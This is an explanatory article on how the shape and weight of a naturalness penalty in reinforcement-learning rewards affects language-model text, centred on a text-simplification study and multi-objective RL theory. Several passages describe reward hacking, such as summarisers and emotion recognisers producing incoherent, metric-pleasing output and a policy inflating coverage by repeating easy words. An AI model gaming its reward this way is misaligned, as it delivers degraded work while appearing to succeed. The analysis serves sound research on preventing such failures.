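# How the Shape of a Penalty Affects the Naturalness of Text from Language Models Trained by Reinforcement Learning

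## Rewards with several terms and the scores that stand for naturalness

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, when a model can already write fluently, to steer its text towards a further goal, such as correct answers, good summaries or vocabulary that a beginner can follow. A single score rarely captures such a goal, so developers add several together. One of these scores often stands for naturalness, which is how closely a text resembles fluent, coherent writing by a competent human.

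Adding a naturalness score to the reward requires choosing its weight relative to the other scores and, less obviously, how to convert it into reward. A linear penalty lowers the reward by the same amount for each point of naturalness lost, while a quadratic penalty, for example, lowers it only slightly for the first points and much more for later ones. *Right at My Level* (2026), a study of text simplification for language learners, reports in one sentence of an appendix that a linear penalty led to relatively unnatural text.

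### The training loop

The language model being trained is called the *policy*. Each round of training starts with a prompt, such as an encyclopedia paragraph with an instruction to rewrite it for beginners. The policy answers the prompt several times, and the answers differ because it draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its current probabilities. Each answer is called a *rollout*. Scoring programs then rate every finished rollout. Some apply a simple rule, such as counting the words that appear on a beginners' list, and others are language models themselves. The rollout's total reward is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by a weight the designer chose in advance. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the tokens in higher-reward rollouts more probable and those in lower-reward rollouts less probable.

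The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the final stage of learning from human feedback in much the same way, with a model of human preferences as the scorer. The policy receives one number per rollout and never sees a corrected text. That number carries little information, but the optimiser does not need to differentiate the score, so it can be a word count or a judge's verdict. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) argues for reinforcement learning on text largely on this ground.

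What counts as a "better" rollout depends on the algorithm. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. Its *advantage* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where rᵢ is the total reward of rollout i. The optimiser applies the same advantage to every token of the rollout, so one clumsy phrase lowers the standing of the whole text, good sentences included. It also limits how far a single update can move the probabilities. Group sizes vary. The DeepSeekMath team drew 64 rollouts per question; DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, drew 16.

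In an invented example, the policy has written four simplifications of one paragraph. *Vocabulary coverage* is the share of a text's content words at or below the learner's level. The *coherence score*, c, is a judge model's rating of the text's naturalness from 0 to 1. Coverage has a weight of 2 and coherence has a weight of 1.

| Rollout | Vocabulary coverage | Coherence score | Total reward | Advantage |
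|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 | +0.82 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | +0.82 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.1 | −1.63 |

The mean reward is 2.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.12. The update pushes A and B up equally, although A reads markedly worse, because A's extra tenth of coverage at weight 2 exactly offsets its two lost tenths of coherence. It pushes D down, although D is as fluent as C. Only differences within the group affect the advantages, so adding a constant to all four rewards would change nothing. Rewarding coherence is therefore equivalent to deducting for missing coherence under GRPO.

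### Why naturalness needs a term of its own

The policy starts out fluent, but training it with a reward that counts only easy words can make it less fluent, because an incoherent string of easy words can score as well as a good simplification.

In an early example, *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus et al., 2017) trained a model to summarise news articles with ROUGE as the reward, a score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a human. It compared this model with one trained only to predict the human summaries word by word. Reinforcement learning raised ROUGE-1, the single-word version of the score, from 38.30 to 41.16, but it made the summaries less readable. On a sample of 100 articles, with five human raters for each summary, the ROUGE-trained model scored 4.18 out of 10 for readability and the other model scored 6.76. The ROUGE-trained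 model's summaries tended to become incoherent towards the end. One contained the string "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and still had a higher ROUGE-1 score than the other models' summaries of the same article. The paper also trained a model on both objectives at once, on the reasoning that the probability a language model assigns to text tracks readability better than word overlap does. This model's ROUGE-1 score was slightly lower, at 39.87, than that of the model trained on ROUGE alone, but its readability score of 7.04 was the highest of the three.

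Such failures are usually called *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward in ways its designers did not want. It still occurs in larger models. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), on recognising emotions in open-ended terms, describes a metric that disregarded synonyms, so extra emotion words did not lower the score and each one might match the right answer. The policy came to produce long, less readable strings of emotion words, and the researchers had to add a length penalty.

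Odd text can also appear simply because the reward does not penalize it. DeepSeek-AI rewarded an early reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, only for correct answers and proper formatting, and its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same passage. For the successor model, DeepSeek-AI added a reward term for the proportion of words in the target language. A test on a smaller model suggests that this term prevented language mixing, since language consistency declined steadily during training without the term but held steady with it. Adding the term left mathematics scores about level and lowered coding scores slightly.

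Rewards for text simplification included a fluency term by 2017. Ordinary training encouraged models to copy the source sentence, and Zhang and Lapata (2017), in *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted theirs to do more. They rewarded a weighted sum of simplicity (weight 1), closeness in meaning to the source (0.25) and fluency (0.5). They included fluency because their measure of simplicity was known to track it poorly. Modern rewards have the same structure, and the biggest change since then has been in how researchers measure fluency.

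### How naturalness becomes a number

Zhang and Lapata scored naturalness with a separate language model trained on simple sentences. The model assigns each word of the output a probability given the words before it, and the score is the geometric mean of those probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 1. (Perplexity, a common measure of fluency, is the inverse of this score.) The score needs no human labels and detects broken grammar, but it rates more predictable text higher, even though good writing is only moderately predictable.

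In *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024) trained a seven-billion-parameter model with the average log-probability of its text under a frozen copy of itself as the only reward. The average reached −0.19 per token for texts of 300 tokens, equivalent to a typical probability of about 83 per cent for each token. This was well above the figure for the human-written continuations, but the model's text was repetitive and unnatural.

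Some scores come from classifiers trained on examples of good and damaged text. In *Towards Coherent and Cohesive Long-form Text Generation*, Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2018) damaged real paragraphs by shuffling sentences or attaching the wrong continuation, then trained a scorer to rate the originals higher. They trained a second scorer in the same way on pairs of neighbouring sentences and used a weighted sum of the two scores as the reward. Bosselut, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2018), in *Discourse-Aware Neural Rewards for Coherent Text Generation*, trained a scorer on sentence order and obtained more coherent and less repetitive text than reinforcement learning on commonly used scores produced. Such a classifier detects the kinds of damage in its training examples but may miss others. Cho and colleagues' paragraph scorer represents each sentence as an average of its words, so scrambling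 the words inside a sentence doesn't change the score. They relied on the second scorer to account for word order.

The current practice is to have a large language model act as a judge. It receives the text and written instructions, often with the source text, and returns a rating. Rita and colleagues used a judge to rate how human-like a film review was, and the simplification study asks for a score from 0 to 100, which it rescales to between 0 and 1. A judge can respond to almost anything a reader would notice, including awkward idiom, and needs no training examples of its own. Its weakness is that its preferences stay fixed while the policy adapts to them. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to write stories, with rewards from a judge that used a fixed list of criteria. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but in comparisons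 the stories showed no consistent improvement over the untrained model's.

A naturalness term is thus another part of the reward that the model can hack. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that each component added to a reward gives the model another way to exploit it.

### The KL penalty

Another way to keep text natural is to keep the policy close to the model it started from. The *KL penalty* lowers the reward as the policy's token probabilities move away from those of the original model. (KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) In the simplest version, the training program divides the probability of each token in a rollout under the policy by its probability under the original model, then takes the logarithm. A token whose probability has risen from 0.1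 to 0.4 contributes log 4, or about 1.39. The program adds up these contributions and multiplies the sum by a coefficient. The coefficient has no standard value. DeepSeekMath used 0.04, and DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001.

Lambert calls this penalty the most popular form of restraint in learning from human feedback as of 2026. Ramamurthy and colleagues explicitly treat it as the naturalness term of the objective. When they removed it from a model learning to continue film reviews in a positive tone, the model easily reached high reward and its perplexity rose. Rita and colleagues ran a similar task without the penalty, and their model got nearly the highest possible reward with a naturalness rating close to zero. With the penalty, small changes in its coefficient drastically altered the model's behaviour.

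A KL penalty still differs from a naturalness score because it depends on the policy as well as the text. The same sentence can receive no penalty early in training and some penalty later. The KL term also penalises wanted changes along with unwanted ones. A policy that learns to write for beginners must abandon many of the original model's word choices, and the penalty applies to those changes however well the result reads. Many training runs therefore combine the two. Runs differ in where the KL penalty enters the calculation and, with GRPO, in the normalisation. Both affect how strongly a naturalness term acts.

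### Weight and shape

The *functional form*, or shape, of a reward term is the rule that turns a score into reward. The *weight* is the number that multiplies the result. If c is the coherence score, the deficit is d = 1 − c, so a perfect text has a deficit of 0. A linear penalty deducts an amount proportional to d, and a quadratic penalty deducts an amount proportional to d². A capped term deducts nothing unless the score falls below a threshold, here 0.8. The table weights each curve so that it deducts 0.4 at a coherence score of 0.6.

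| Coherence score | Linear: d | Quadratic: 2.5 × d² | Capped: 2 × (d − 0.2), or 0 if d is below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With the endpoints matched, the curves differ only in shape, which determines the *slope*, the change in reward for a small change in the score. A drop in the score from 1.0 to 0.9 lowers the reward by 0.1 on the linear curve, 0.025 on the quadratic one and 0 on the capped one. A drop from 0.7 to 0.6 lowers it by 0.1, 0.175 and 0.2, respectively. The endpoints need matching because squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller. A designer who replaces d with d² without changing the weight therefore weakens the penalty everywhere as well as changing its shape, and cannot tell afterwards which change altered the text.

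The four rollouts from before show that changing the weight of a penalty has a different effect from changing its shape. Doubling the weight of the linear coherence term gives B and C an advantage of +1 each and A and D −1 each. Fluency counts for more in every rollout, and C draws level with B despite its harder vocabulary. With the original weight and the quadratic curve in the table, the advantages are +0.32 for A, +1.17 for B, +0.11 for C and −1.59 for D. A's deduction is the same as under the linear penalty, but B loses much less for its small lapse, so A and B are no longer tied.

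Published rewards often define the shape of a penalty separately from its weight. *TextCloak* (2026), which trains a policy to rewrite texts so that nobody can usefully fine-tune a model on them without permission, has a naturalness term that is zero above a threshold and equals the shortfall below it. A separate coefficient sets how much the shortfall counts. More often the shape is linear by default. Zhang and Lapata multiply the fluency score by its weight, and DeepSeek-AI adds the share of target-language words unchanged.

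Whether a reward is linear also depends on which score is used. Zhang and Lapata reward the average word probability itself, whereas Rita and colleagues, in their experiment on probability, reward its logarithm. Each reward is linear in its own score, but the two treat bad text very differently. If the probability halves from 0.2 to 0.1, the first reward falls by 0.1 and the second by 0.69. If it halves from 0.02 to 0.01, the first falls by only 0.01 and the second still falls by 0.69.

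## The text-simplification study that replaced a linear coherence penalty

The remark about linear penalties comes from a project by Jinhong Jeong, Junghun Park and Youngjae Yu, of Yonsei University and Seoul National University. They wanted a small language model that could rewrite any text for a language learner at a chosen level. They described their training method, Re-RIGHT, in *Right at My Level*, published in July 2026 in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting.

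Earlier research suggests that learners need to know 95 to 98 per cent of the words in a text to read it fluently. Asking a large model for easy words does not achieve this. The researchers had GPT-5.2 rewrite English Wikipedia passages for level A1, the lowest of six levels in a European standard for language ability. Only 45.1 per cent of the content words in the rewrites were at that level, compared with 20.2 per cent in the originals. These figures are not directly comparable with the 95 to 98 per cent range because they leave out names and function words such as "the". Averaged over the models tested, prompting raised A1 coverage by 22.4 percentage points in English but by less in other languages, including 10.3 points in Korean.

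Reinforcement learning had already helped simplify English sentences in *Aligning Sentence Simplification with ESL Learner’s Proficiency for Language Acquisition* (Li, Arase and Crespi, 2025), which rewarded a model for using words at the learner's level and for producing sentences of the right difficulty. That method needed no pairs of original and simplified texts, but it needed sentences labelled by level, whereas Re-RIGHT needs only word lists. Jeong, Park and Yu collected 43,786 words with their levels in English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese, and took 8,057 high-quality Wikipedia articles as the texts to simplify. Each prompt pairs a passage of up to 512 tokens with a target level, so the same passage can appear once for beginners and again for advanced learners.

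The policy is Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter model, and the study trains a single copy on all four languages and every level. It uses GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt. The KL penalty has a coefficient of 0.002, twice the value in DeepSeek-R1 and a twentieth of the value in DeepSeekMath. Training covered a quarter of the data, roughly 15,600 prompts and 125,000 rollouts, and by then the reward had almost stopped rising.

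### The three reward terms

The total reward is a weighted sum of vocabulary coverage (weight 2), preservation of meaning (weight 1) and coherence (weight 1). The researchers chose the weights by trial and found that a relatively high weight on coverage kept training stable.

The coverage term is

coverage reward = coverage of the rollout − coverage of the source text

Words missing from the lists count as too difficult. All eight rollouts for a prompt share the same source text, so under GRPO the subtraction has no effect on training. The formula counts every occurrence of a word, so repeating easy words raises coverage. For example, if six of a rollout's ten content words are easy, repeating one of those six five more times raises coverage from 0.6 (6/10) to 0.73 (11/15) while making the text worse.

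The meaning term works sentence by sentence. A program matches each source sentence with the group of one to four rollout sentences that most resembles it, so the policy can split a long sentence without losing reward. A small model trained to recognise whether one statement implies another then checks each match in both directions:

- 1 if the source sentence and its match imply each other
- 0.5 if the implication holds in only one direction
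- 0 if it holds in neither

The meaning reward is averaged over all source sentences. A rollout with fewer sentences than its source receives no reward, which discourages the policy from merging sentences even where a human editor would merge them.

A larger model, Qwen3-14B, judges coherence. It receives the source text and the rollout, and returns a whole number from 0 to 100 for how natural the rollout reads as a rewrite of the source. In the judge's instructions, a score from 80 to 99 means highly natural text with minor slips, 60 to 79 means understandable text with several awkward expressions, 30 to 59 means clearly machine-generated text that is often unnatural or repetitive, and lower scores mean broken language. The researchers also instructed the judge to penalise repeated template phrases strongly, because they expected reward hacking to take that form.

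Dividing the judge's number by 100 gives the coherence score, c. The coherence reward is then

coherence reward = max(1 − ((1 − c) / 0.4)², 0) − 0.05 × J

Ignoring the last part of the formula, a perfect score earns 1, and a score at or below the floor of 0.6 earns 0. The researchers chose 0.6 because it is the top of the range for clearly machine-generated text. The 0.4 in the formula is the distance from the floor to a perfect score.

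The last part is a small deduction for copying, based on J, the Jaccard similarity between the difficult words in the source and those in the rollout. J is the number of words the two sets share divided by the number of distinct words across both. If the source has 20 difficult words and the rollout keeps 10 of them and adds none, J is 0.5 and the deduction is 0.025. A word-for-word copy has a J of 1 and loses the maximum of 0.05.

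Under this reward, a copy of the source gains no coverage, but it preserves the meaning completely and could receive a perfect coherence score, for a total of 0 + 1 + 1 − 0.05 = 1.95. The researchers do not report total rewards, but applying the formulas to the untrained model's average test scores gives roughly 1.81 before any copying deduction. An untrained policy would therefore do better, on average, by copying the source than by simplifying it. The trained policy's scores give about 2.16, so simplifying earns a higher reward than copying once the policy is good at it. The 0.05 deduction is much smaller than either difference between copying and simplifying, and its main effect is probably to separate rollouts with otherwise similar rewards.

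*SQUREL at TSAR 2025 Shared Task* (Sokova, Bezobrazova and Orăsan, 2025) describes a simplification system that also transforms a score before adding it to the reward. It cubes the meaning score to penalise departures from the source more strictly. The cube is steepest near a perfect score, whereas Re-RIGHT's quadratic is flattest there and gets steeper towards the floor. A fall in the meaning score from 1.0 to 0.9 lowers its cube by 0.27, while a fall from 0.7 to 0.6 lowers it by 0.13.

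### The observation in the appendix

Re-RIGHT originally used a linear coherence penalty. Its appendix on reward details reports that this penalty "consistently encourages the trained policy model to generate relatively unnatural outputs". The researchers adopted a quadratic penalty to fix this.

That sentence is the only evidence on the linear penalty in *Right at My Level*, which includes no coherence scores, training curves or text samples from a linear run. "Consistently" suggests that the problem came up more than once, but doesn't specify whether it recurred across training runs, languages or individual rollouts. "Relatively unnatural" could mean less natural than the quadratic run's output or the untrained model's. The researchers may have noticed the problem by reading the text or from the judge's scores. If they relied on the scores, any faults in the judge would also affect the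 finding.

The paper's text also omits the formula for the linear penalty and defines only the quadratic one, though it links to a public repository for the training code. At least two linear versions would have been natural choices. One uses the coherence score itself as the reward, which deducts 0.2 at a score of 0.8. The other keeps the floor at 0.6 and draws a straight line from there to a perfect score, which deducts 0.5 at a score of 0.8. The quadratic penalty deducts 0.25 at that score, slightly more than the first linear version and half as much as the second.

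The paper's two descriptions of the quadratic penalty do not settle which linear version the researchers had tried. In the main text, its purpose is "to impose a greater penalty on low-quality rollouts". In the appendix, it "attenuates coherence score reduction during training", which sounds like a milder penalty. Both could be correct if the main text compares bad rollouts with good ones on the same curve, while the appendix compares the quadratic with the old linear penalty. If so, the researchers more likely tried the second linear version, but this is an inference from the wording.

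Other things may also have changed along with the shape. The researchers could have introduced the floor or the copying deduction at the same time as the quadratic, or revised the judge's instructions between runs, and any of these could have made the text more natural. The observation is credible as a report of what three researchers saw while building a system, since they had no obvious reason to invent it, but it is much weaker evidence that the linear shape caused the unnatural text.

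### Results with the quadratic penalty

The published results all come from the quadratic version. The researchers averaged coherence ratings of the test passages from two models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-32B, so that the judge used in training would not also evaluate the trained model. The table gives every score on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Language | Coverage: source | Coverage: untrained | Coverage: trained | Meaning: untrained | Meaning: trained | Coherence: untrained | Coherence: trained |
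|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58.3 | 72.6 | 81.6 | 75.3 | 80.8 | 86.9 | 82.9 |
| Japanese | 46.6 | 53.9 | 71.9 | 65.4 | 78.0 | 88.7 | 81.4 |
| Korean | 48.8 | 55.2 | 70.4 | 75.7 | 87.1 | 89.1 | 84.4 |
| Chinese | 44.8 | 55.2 | 80.2 | 62.0 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 83.7 |

(The trained model's Japanese scores come from the paper's level-by-level results. The Japanese row in its main table repeats the averages for all four languages, apparently by mistake.)

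Training raised coverage and meaning but lowered coherence in every language. Chinese gained the most coverage, 25 points, and lost 6.5 points of coherence. English gained 9 points of coverage and lost 4 points of coherence. The quadratic penalty therefore limited the loss of naturalness, at least as the judges measured it, but did not prevent it.

The trained model had higher coverage than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all four languages, and it preserved meaning better. Its coherence was lower than GPT-5.2's in every language. Compared with Gemini's, its coherence was equal in English and lower in the other three.

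Coherence also depended heavily on the target level. For English, it fell from 88.6 at C2, the most advanced level, to 77.7 at A2 and 76.4 at A1. The last two scores are in the range that the training judge's instructions assign to text with several awkward expressions. Beginners, who most need simplified text, got the least natural versions.

These patterns extend beyond encyclopedia articles and beyond one policy model. On news articles, which the policy had not trained on, coherence stayed within about 1.5 points of the scores in the table. When the researchers repeated the training with Gemma 3 4B as the policy, coverage again rose and coherence again fell in every language, with Chinese coherence dropping from 92.1 to 80.3. Neither test included a linear penalty, so the results support the Re-RIGHT reward as a whole but not the choice of a quadratic penalty.

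### Training without the coherence term

The researchers also ran an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one part of a system at a time to find out what each part contributes. The table gives averages over the four languages and all levels.

| Setting | Coverage | Meaning | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 59.2 | 69.5 | 88.7 |
| Full reward | 76.0 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| Meaning term without sentence splitting | 74.0 | 73.3 | 83.7 |
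| No meaning term | 84.0 | 52.7 | 83.1 |
| No coherence term | 88.6 | 79.4 | 54.6 |

Without the coherence term, the policy reached the highest coverage of any setting and preserved meaning almost as well as with the full reward. But its coherence score fell to 54.6, in the range for clearly machine-generated text. The meaning term evidently did little to keep the text natural, since a model that checks whether one sentence implies another can accept clumsy sentences. The KL penalty did not keep the text natural either, assuming this run kept the coefficient of 0.002.

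Removing the meaning term, by contrast, left coherence at 83.1, the same as with the full reward, but lowered the meaning score by almost 28 points. The judge was instructed to consider only how naturally the rollout read, and a text can read naturally while misrepresenting its source.

The ablation is good evidence that this reward needs a coherence term, but it can't show what shape the term should have, because it compares only the quadratic term with no term at all. Coherence was 28.5 points higher with the quadratic term, and a linear term might have achieved nearly all of that gain or much less. Testing this would require runs with a linear term, matched weights, and several runs of each kind to tell a small difference from chance. The paper reports one set of scores for each setting.

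### Awkward output and the limits of the judges

The quadratic penalty did not remove all the unnatural text. The researchers include an A1 version of a biography of the astronaut Judith Resnik, in which the policy wrote that she "worked in electricity, software, medicine, flew planes, and also worked for NASA". The policy had replaced "pilot" with easier words that do not fit the grammar of the list. It also changed the Challenger disaster to the "Challenger problem", which is easy to read but badly understates what happened. In a Korean example, the policy wrote the same sentence for the easiest and hardest target levels. The researchers report that both kinds of failure are more common in languages other than English.

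Similar phrasing appears in a sample that the paper presents as ordinary output. The source article, on pigeon photography, describes a bird wearing an aluminium harness that carries a miniature camera with a time delay. In the A1 version, the pigeon has "a small metal thing on its chest", and the camera "worked after a short time". The words are easy, but a learner would struggle to tell what the device was. At B2, three levels higher, the policy had enough vocabulary to write that the camera worked after a short delay.

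The researchers attribute some of the awkwardness to the size of their models (four billion parameters for the policy and 14 billion for the judge) and expect larger ones to write more naturally. If they are right, the problem with the linear penalty may also depend on model size, because a stronger policy could produce text that is both easy to read and fluent, and would then be less likely to trade one for the other.

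The researchers also acknowledge that the evidence on meaning and coherence comes largely from automated scoring, and that finding out whether the texts help learners may require long-term studies with people. The coherence judge is given the source alongside the rewrite, and it tends to give lower scores as the two texts become less alike, however well the rewrite reads. Good simplification for beginners has to depart from the source, so some of the fall in coherence from 88.7 to 83.1 may reflect greater distance from the original rather than worse writing, and there is no way to separate the two using the scores.

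The choice of evaluation judges adds another uncertainty. Qwen3-32B belongs to the same model family as the main policy and the training judge, Qwen3-14B. Models from one family may score text similarly, so a policy that had learned to produce text the training judge rates highly could also get inflated scores from Qwen3-32B. The other evaluation judge, Gemma 3 27B, comes from a different family, but the paper reports only the average of the two judges' scores.

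On the two easiest English levels, GPT-5.2 scored 75.8 for coherence and the untrained four-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 83.7, with similar coverage of 52.4 and 50.4 per cent. This gap is hard to explain by naturalness alone, because GPT-5.2 is by far the more capable model. GPT-5.2 may have lost points for rewording the passages more freely, or the Qwen judge may have been biased towards Qwen's phrasing.

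## Why a linear penalty can favour unnatural text

*Right at My Level* does not explain why its linear coherence penalty led to unnatural text. One possible cause is that a linear penalty subtracts the same amount of reward for every lost point of naturalness. As long as easier words add more reward than the penalty subtracts, the policy gains by making the text less natural, even if it already reads badly.

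### A constant exchange rate

Suppose the coherence score enters the reward unchanged, with Re-RIGHT's weights and without the meaning term or the copying deduction:

total reward = 2 × coverage + coherence score

With both scores on a scale of 0 to 100, half a point of extra coverage makes up for one lost point of coherence, whether coherence falls from 95 to 94 or from 35 to 34. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) compares such weights to market prices. A mine that produces several minerals can value each at a fixed price per kilo, regardless of how much it has of the others. Naturalness is different because a reader can ignore one clumsy phrase in a good text but may struggle to follow the text after several.

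The following example and its coherence scores are invented. The source sentence is "The volcano erupted and buried the settlement in ash." The beginners' list includes "open", "leave", "town", "mountain", "old" and "fire", but not "volcano", "erupt" or "ash".

| Rewrite | Coverage | Coherence score | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The volcano erupted and left the town under ash. | 0.4 | 0.95 | 1.75 | −1.60 |
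| The volcano opened and left the town under ash. | 0.6 | 0.85 | 2.05 | −0.06 |
| The mountain opened and left the town under ash. | 0.8 | 0.65 | 2.25 | +0.96 |
| The mountain opened and left the town under old fire. | 1.0 | 0.20 | 2.20 | +0.71 |

The stilted "mountain opened" sentence gets the highest reward. Replacing "volcano" with "mountain" adds 0.4 through coverage and subtracts only 0.2 through coherence. Replacing "ash" with "old fire" lowers the reward slightly overall, but if GRPO drew these four rollouts, it would still make the "old fire" sentence more probable, because its reward is above the group's average. GRPO would also make the only fully natural sentence much less probable.

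In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) criticise linear sums because several slightly good scores can offset one very bad score, and because raising an already satisfactory score adds as much to the total as raising an unacceptably low one.

The result changes if the linear penalty has a floor at 0.6. Its slope is then 2.5, so it takes 1.25 points of coverage to make up for one lost point of coherence. The "volcano opened" sentence then scores higher than "mountain opened", by 1.83 to 1.73. But further losses of coherence below the floor add no penalty, so the "old fire" sentence scores highest, at 2.00.

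### What a weighted sum can select

Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains a policy on several scores at once. Researchers in this field call a weighted sum of this kind *linear scalarisation*, and they call the set of best available compromises the *Pareto front*. A policy is on the front if no other policy improves one of its scores without lowering another.

On a graph with coverage on the horizontal axis and coherence on the vertical axis, all points with the same total reward lie on a straight line. With the weights above, coherence falls by two points along this line for every point of coverage gained. Maximising the reward means sliding the line outwards until it just touches the front. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same geometry to explain how the compromises that a fixed set of weights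 can reach depend on the shape of the front.

If the front is straight, maximising the sum leads to an extreme. Suppose each point of coverage gained lowers coherence by 1.5 points, however many hard words the policy has already replaced. Every replacement then raises the sum, so the policy continues until it runs out of hard words. If coherence falls by 2.5 points instead, every replacement lowers the sum and the policy makes none. At exactly 2, all the compromises tie. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two options, one scoring 0.2 and 0.8 on the two objectives and the other 0.8 and 0.2. With equal weights, both options and every random mixture of them earn the same total, so the weights do not determine which one training will find.

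If the front bows outwards, each further point of coverage lowers coherence by more than the last, and the sum can be highest at a compromise between the two. For example, let x be the gain in coverage and let the coherence score be 1 − 2x². The total is then 2x + 1 − 2x², which is highest at x = 0.5. There, coherence is falling by two points per point of coverage, which equals the exchange rate, but the coherence score has already dropped to 0.5. A linear penalty determines the slope at the optimum but sets no minimum for coherence, so the text there may be good or bad.

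If the front has a dent, no weights in a linear sum will select the compromises inside it. The 2014 survey describes a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site, perhaps to please more clients, even though no pair of prices makes it the most valuable. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) tested linear scalarisation on an artificial problem with a dented front, and 100 runs found only extreme solutions. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), a linear sum also missed compromises on a dented version of Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine must travel further to reach more valuable treasure. Chebyshev scalarisation, which is nonlinear, found more of them but not all.

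These results apply less directly to language models, which sample their words at random. Qiu and colleagues prove that when policies can act at random, the set of average scores they can achieve has no dents, because mixtures of other policies fill them, so weighted sums can reach the whole front. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the front as part of the surface of a flat-sided shape whose corners are policies that never act at random, so the best choice jumps from corner to corner as the weights change. Lu and colleagues nevertheless argue that fixed weights miss good compromises in language models, because the scores are highly nonlinear in the model's parameters. Both positions can be right, since the proof covers every possible policy in a finite problem, while training reaches only those that the network can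 represent and the optimiser can find.

### Averages and individual texts

Mixing policies fills a dent in the trade-off curve only on average. In an example from the survey, one action scores 3 points on the first objective and none on the second, another does the reverse, and a third scores 1 point on each. Alternating between the first two gives an average of 1.5 on each objective, which beats the third. A good average is enough for a mining company, which can sell its minerals in bulk. But a language learner reads only one simplification of a text, and isn't helped by an excellent version that the policy might have written instead.

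A linear coherence term can't capture this difference, because its average depends only on the average coherence score. Suppose one policy always writes texts that score 0.80, while another scores 0.90 nine times out of ten and 0 the rest of the time, for an average of 0.81. If both policies have equal coverage, the linear term favours the second, even though a tenth of its answers are gibberish.

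*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) distinguishes between averaging scores before applying a reward curve and applying the curve to each attempt's scores before averaging. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) illustrates the need for the second method with medical treatment, where each patient cares about their own cure and side effects, not the average patient's. With a linear curve, the two methods give the same result. GRPO transforms each rollout's score separately, so a curved penalty can treat a policy that mixes high and low scores differently from a steady policy with the same average.

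A linear term neither encourages nor discourages uneven quality. It is unknown whether uneven quality was part of the problem in Re-RIGHT, because the paper reports how much coverage varied between texts but gives only averages for coherence.

### An estimate from the published scores

Re-RIGHT's ablation gives a rough idea of the shape of its front. Coherence fell by a third of a point for each point of coverage gained between the untrained model and the full reward, and by 2.3 points for each point gained between the full reward and the reward without its coherence term. The front therefore seems to bow outwards, and an exchange rate of 2 falls between these two slopes.

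If the reward were simply 2 × coverage + coherence score, the full-reward policy would earn 2.35 and the policy trained without a coherence term would earn 2.32. This linear reward would therefore be almost the same for text that the judges rated 83.1 for coherence and text they rated 54.6. On a parabola through the three points, it is highest at a coverage of about 80 and a coherence of about 76. The training judge's instructions describe text in that coherence range as having several awkward expressions, which fits what the researchers observed.

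If the linear penalty has its floor at 0.6, the slope above the floor is 2.5, and the same parabola instead puts the optimum at a coverage of about 71 and a coherence of about 88. That coherence is higher than the quadratic run achieved, so the exchange rate would predict more natural text with the linear penalty. The appendix's wording makes this version the more likely one. If it is correct, the exchange rate cannot explain the unnatural text unless many rollouts fell below the floor.

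Three points give little basis for drawing a curve, and the untrained model may not be on the front. But the calculation shows that the explanation depends on a formula that the paper does not give.

### The judge's preference for the source

Another explanation is that the judge tends to mark down rewrites that differ from the source, so a steep linear penalty also deducts for good rewriting, starting from the first departure. The policy may be able to gain coverage with the smallest penalty by replacing hard words one at a time and keeping the old sentence structure, which the easy words often don't fit.

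In an invented example, a word-by-word replacement reaches a coverage of 0.5 and a free rewrite reaches 0.6. The free rewrite reads better, but the judge scores it 0.82 and the replacement 0.92 because the replacement is closer to the source.

| Coherence reward | Word-by-word replacement | Free rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, no floor | 1.92 | 2.02 |
| Linear, floor at 0.6 | 1.80 | 1.75 |
| Quadratic, floor at 0.6 | 1.96 | 2.00 |

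Only the linear penalty with a floor favours the word-by-word replacement. It can also make copying the source the best option. Under Re-RIGHT's full reward, a perfect copy would still earn 1.95 with this penalty, but the published policy's average scores would earn only about 1.91, down from 2.16 with the quadratic penalty. The judge's preference for the source thus accounts for the unnatural text under the linear penalty, which is hard to explain by the exchange rate.

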